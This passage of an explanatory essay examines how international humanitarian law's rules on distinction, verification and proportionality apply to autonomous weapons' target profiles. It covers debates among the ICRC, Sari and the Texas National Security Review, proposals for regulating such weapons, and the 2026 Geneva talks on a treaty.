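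A tank is also military by nature, but its outline shows less about whether it is a lawful target. A tank in a museum contributes nothing to military action, and destroying a burnt-out one offers no military advantage. A profile that matches friendly tanks can be a serious military fault without breaching the rules that protect civilians, because the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary.

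A lorry's legal status depends on its use. If an army requisitions a civilian lorry to take soldiers to the front, the lorry can be a lawful target during that journey, but it is usually a civilian object again once the army returns it. Its radar echo and heat signature may be the same throughout.

People are the hardest targets to describe. Enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets until they surrender, fall into enemy hands or become too badly wounded or ill to defend themselves. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities, which can depend on their intentions. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base stays protected if the aim is to sell them but loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy. The thief may move in exactly the same way in either case. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium treat it as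 surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that this difficulty is overstated. The treaty protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so nobody has to infer an unexpressed one. It also argues that machines can already recognise gestures such as dropping a weapon and raising both hands. The ICRC replies that a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may produce similar readings. Trials with people surrendering in smoke, in poor light and at odd angles could help resolve this part of the disagreement.

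### The attacker's duties

The duty of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at military objectives. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include those "not directed at a specific military objective". Article 57 requires whoever plans or decides upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. Attackers must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Under the rule of proportionality, the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage.

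If there is doubt, the treaty requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, and that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not a military objective, but it doesn't specify how sure they must be. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), national manuals differ on how much doubt is enough. Britain's applies the presumption only when there is "substantial doubt", Norway's allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France's requires "reasonable certainty". Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, prefers a sliding standard that depends on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Signal detection theory similarly sets a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error would be.

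All these standards apply to the object about to be hit, so whether a profile meets them depends on the surrounding traffic as well as on the profile itself. If the friendly flights over Iraq in 2003 had been airliners, a profile that wrongly matched one in 1,000 of them would not by itself have met even Norway's standard, because most matches would have been airliners. A profile that wrongly matched one in 10,000 would have met Norway's standard but would hardly have given "reasonable certainty". The same profile would easily meet both standards in a sky with few airliners.

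### Whether a class can be a "specific" objective

The phrase "specific military objective" could mean one particular tank or every enemy tank in a certain valley. If it means one object that a person has picked out, a weapon that searches for its own targets is hard to use lawfully.

Some lawyers and campaigners take the narrow view. Sari cites a 2016 paper in which Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued that a person must apply legal judgement to each specific objective at the time of the attack. Court decisions give this reading some support. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, appeal judges held that civilian and military targets must be distinguished case by case, not by the character of the zone where an attack took place. But the case did not concern weapons that choose their own targets, so it doesn't settle whether a person has to make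 the distinction each time.

Others accept a description that covers a class of targets. Marco Sassòli, whom Sari also cites, argues that planners may work long before an attack and far from it if they define the parameters the machine applies and ensure that it has the information to apply them.

The ICRC's position lies between these views. It treats each strike on a particular person or object as a separate attack, but one that begins when somebody activates the weapon. At that moment the commander must ensure that anything that could trigger a strike would be a lawful target, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. If P is the set of objects that match the profile, A the objects the weapon could meet, and L the lawful targets, the requirement is

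P ∩ A ⊆ L,

which means that every matching object within the weapon's reach must be lawful. A commander can satisfy it with a narrower profile, a smaller area or a shorter search. The ICRC limits the duty to changes that are reasonably foreseeable, but it would count an attack as indiscriminate if the user could expect civilian vehicles to trigger the weapon.

*Bombs, Bots* disagrees on that point. In its example, an anti-tank weapon searches an area that also contains heavy construction vehicles, and may hit some of them. The article argues that using the weapon could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is militarily critical, no more discriminate weapon is available, and the risk to civilians is not excessive. The dispute is over whether an expected false positive counts as incidental harm, which the commander may weigh against the military advantage, or as an attack on a civilian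 object, which no advantage can justify.

The article's best argument for treating harm to misidentified civilians as incidental is a hypothetical city command centre with five to ten civilians inside. The attacker could drop a bomb that kills everyone, which the example assumes would be proportionate. The alternative is an armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, and would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians. The article concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, and that the duty to minimise harm would even oblige the attacker to use it. One objection is that the drone picks out a cleaner and shoots at that person, whereas the bomb's civilian victims happen to be nearby. The article replies that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases, and that the drone is not an agent with its own aims.

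This reply is persuasive for a single building that is itself a lawful target, with known occupants and a known number of expected mistakes. It's much weaker for a drone that searches a whole district, because the people it might shoot are not all inside a single military objective. The example also leaves out a third option, a drone whose operator approves each shot. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may require an attacker to use a weapon that allows human intervention where that is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

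### Sari's argument about verification

Sari accepts that verification concerns individual objects, but concludes that machines may do part of it. The argument has six steps.

1. Article 57 requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", meaning the actual people or objects. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military as a class does not establish that the thing a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.
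2. Verification consists of four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal character, and confirming that the thing about to be hit is the one that was assessed. Sari calls the last task "individuation".
3. In NATO's targeting procedure, different people carry out these tasks at different times. A headquarters may approve a target weeks in advance, but verification is complete only when somebody positively identifies the target just before the attack.
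4. When people send out a weapon to search for a class, they can decide in advance that the class is military. They cannot individuate a target that nobody has found yet, so verification remains incomplete when they activate the weapon.
5. The ICRC holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that with autonomous weapons they must do so before activation. If part of verification has to happen later, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Neither the ICRC nor most states accept that conclusion.
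6. The way out is to give up the claim that a machine may never make a legal assessment. Article 57 places the duty on people but does not restrict the instruments they use to fulfil it. A machine may therefore carry out any of the four tasks if it does so to the standard the law requires of people.

The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target limits this freedom. If a person could verify the target more reliably, the attacker must involve one, other things being equal. But if waiting for a person would lose the military advantage, Sari thinks a sufficiently capable machine could verify the target alone.

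Proportionality raises the same timing problem, since nobody can estimate the harm around a target before knowing where it is. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send its data to a person, which slows the attack. It can weigh the harm on its own, which Sari considers beyond current systems. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects anything civilian nearby, which greatly limits its usefulness.

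The fourth step is the most open to challenge. If a commander has good evidence that every matching object in an area is a lawful target, that evidence covers whichever one the weapon picks. The ICRC's position therefore doesn't have to rule out every autonomous weapon. Sari could reply that the evidence goes out of date and that the duty continues until the strike, which is a good reason to keep searches short. The challenge also applies only where such evidence exists, such as in the desert near Sebha, where the RAF used Brimstone's search mode in 2011.

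Sari argues that, in mixed surroundings, a weapon gives effect to the presumption of civilian status by holding fire below a set confidence level. That is true only if the weapon's confidence reflects its accuracy, which was not the case for the US Air Force's experimental recogniser.

Sari applies the argument to two weapons, starting with Harpy. Sari considers Harpy's share of verification modest because the weapon confirms a target by the same feature that defines the target class, a hostile radar's transmission. This assessment seems too generous, because somebody still has to establish that only the enemy is operating those models of radar in the area.

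The second is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with a learned recogniser. In normal use the operator assigns each bomb a target, but Sari imagines a version that searches for several classes of target, ranks what it finds and tracks the one it chooses until impact. Its learned features would only be proxies for what matters legally. The radar networks that identified vehicles partly by the ground around them show how badly such proxies can fail in a new place.

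### Four positions on regulation

Some argue that existing law is enough because it regulates attacks, and the same weapon may be harmless in one place and indiscriminate in another. For example, an anti-ship missile that homes on any large echo has a very broad target profile, but a commander who understands the profile and has recently searched the area can use it safely on an empty sea. In that case, they argue, a rule requiring a narrower profile would add nothing. *Bombs, Bots* adds that the mistakes of weapons with simple target profiles are fairly predictable, so commanders can plan for them.

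But commanders don't always know the profile or control the setting, as the Jag Vivek accident and the US Army's poor knowledge of Patriot's preset data showed. The article could also mislead a commander by assuming that warships have no civilian counterparts for which they could reasonably be mistaken, and that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners. The attacks on Atlantic Conveyor and Iran Air Flight 655 show that such mistakes happen.

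**Weapons should search only for objects that are military by nature.** The ICRC wants a treaty to include this limit because such objects are less likely to change status between activation and strike, and are usually easier to recognise. A profile based on a military submarine's signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily match trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Most autonomous weapons in use already attack military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, so armed forces would give up little by accepting the limit.

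This rule does not account for civilians near a target. Suppose a weapon with a narrow target profile recognises enemy tanks perfectly and finds one parked beneath a block of flats. The tank is military by nature, but attacking it could kill dozens of residents, and nothing in the profile describes the flats. The ICRC therefore proposes further limits on the area, duration and number of strikes, and would allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This last condition would probably protect more civilians than the limit on target types, but it would also restrict armed forces more, since they often fight in and around towns.

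Such a rule would have to cover everything in the area of use that matches the weapon's target profile, not only the intended targets. Otherwise, a navy that fires its missiles only at warships could claim to comply even if those missiles home on any large ship.

**Target profiles of people should be banned.** The ICRC recommends this, and Article 36 has campaigned for it. Their strongest argument is that a person's status can change within seconds, and the signs of the change vary too much to write into a profile. Even a machine that recognised every enemy uniform could shoot an unconscious soldier. The ICRC adds that deploying large numbers of weapons that can't recognise surrender or wounds might break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which left anti-vehicle mines legal, is a precedent.

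*Bombs, Bots* replies that the law judges people by the information reasonably available to them. An infantry soldier in a trench may see that an enemy is helpless when a pilot overhead cannot, so the law doesn't require the same of both. By the same reasoning, a drone with poor sensors would be required to recognise less. The ICRC answers that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. This seems right, since an army could otherwise reduce its duties by buying worse sensors. The two positions may be closer than they appear, because the article also accepts that attackers must choose the less harmful of the weapons available.

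A ban on target profiles of people would not protect bus passengers from a weapon whose vehicle profile is broad enough to include a bus. If the ban depended on the designers' purpose, it would also miss an anti-vehicle mine sensitive enough for an adult to set off. A ban on any profile that a person on foot can match would cover the mine but still not protect the bus passengers.

**Machines may come to distinguish civilians from combatants better than frightened soldiers do.** A soldier who waits to be sure may be killed, but a drone can wait without risking its operator's life. If losing a drone is a hundredth as bad as losing a soldier, the drone should require evidence 100 times as strong before it fires. It could then shoot fewer civilians than a soldier does, even if its sensors were no better than human eyes. On the USS Vincennes, the computer correctly recorded that the airliner was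 climbing, while stressed crew members reported that it was descending.

This advantage disappears when a miss would kill other people, as it could with a gun that defends a ship. It also depends on commanders setting the higher threshold, and they may prefer a lower one to avoid wasting drones. Changed conditions are a harder test. If an army adopts new uniforms, soldiers can warn one another, but a thousand drones running the same recogniser may all make the same mistake until somebody retrains it. Software has already classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. To establish that machines distinguish better than people, testers would have to test both on the same scenes, including unfamiliar ones, and count each kind of error.

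### Profiles of protected things

A second profile for things a weapon must not attack, such as vehicles with a red cross or red crescent, has some value as an additional check. It can only prevent attacks the weapon would otherwise make, so it cannot cause new wrong strikes in the same place. It might still lead to more wrong strikes if it encouraged commanders to use the weapon in busier places.

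Adding an ambulance detector may also do little to reduce wrong matches. Suppose 200 vehicles in a town match a broad vehicle profile, of which 16 are military, four are ambulances and 180 are other civilian vehicles. A perfect ambulance detector would reduce the wrong matches from 184 to 180, so nearly 92 per cent of the remaining matches would still be wrong.

Protecting the other 180 would require their owners to mark them too, which would reverse the burden the law sets. Combatants have to distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or prepare to attack, for example by wearing uniforms or carrying their weapons openly. Civilians don't have to wear anything to be protected, because attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if in doubt. Even medical emblems only make protected people and vehicles easier to recognise and don't create the protection, so an ambulance that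 has lost its markings is still protected.

A weapon that attacked everything without a recognised mark would treat a missing mark as evidence against a vehicle, which is the same mistake as treating a missing IFF reply as proof of hostility. It would endanger people who had never heard of the scheme, couldn't get the markings or had markings the sensor couldn't read. An enemy could also misuse the marks, and if commanders then stopped trusting the marks, civilians who relied on them would be in greater danger.

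### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. An expert group has been drafting possible rules in a document called the rolling text.

The 5 June 2026 version of the draft, which Sari analyses, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. A weapon still counts if people define a set of potential targets or their characteristics in advance, but not if those planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The draft would therefore cover a munition released to search for any tank of a certain model. It would probably exclude a salvo fired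 at a column that scouts had found, although people could dispute how large or scattered a "group" may be.

The draft would prohibit some autonomous weapons and require armed forces to use the rest in line with existing law, under human judgement and control suited to the context. The provisions Sari quotes don't limit the types of target, and Sari complains that the draft doesn't specify which parts of target selection a machine may perform. A version the experts discussed in September 2025 defined identification as matching a person or object against "a pre-determined target profile", but the December text dropped the definition.

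At the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most members wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. More than 100 states had been pressing for new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a campaign to negotiate a treaty within a year.

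*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night of the talks. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold favours a treaty, but the Guardian's report also attributes the final failure to Russian objections. Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier in the week. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also records that the members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

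The expert group will continue drafting until 2028, and whether the result should be binding depends on its recommendation, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The group's mandate no longer mentions "prohibitions and restrictions". This matters for target profiles because limiting them to objects that are military by nature would be a restriction, and banning profiles of people would be a prohibition. The experts may still propose either, but any member can block the proposal.

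Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments did this with treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and could adopt limits on target profiles in the same way. Russia, the United States and China stayed out of both treaties.
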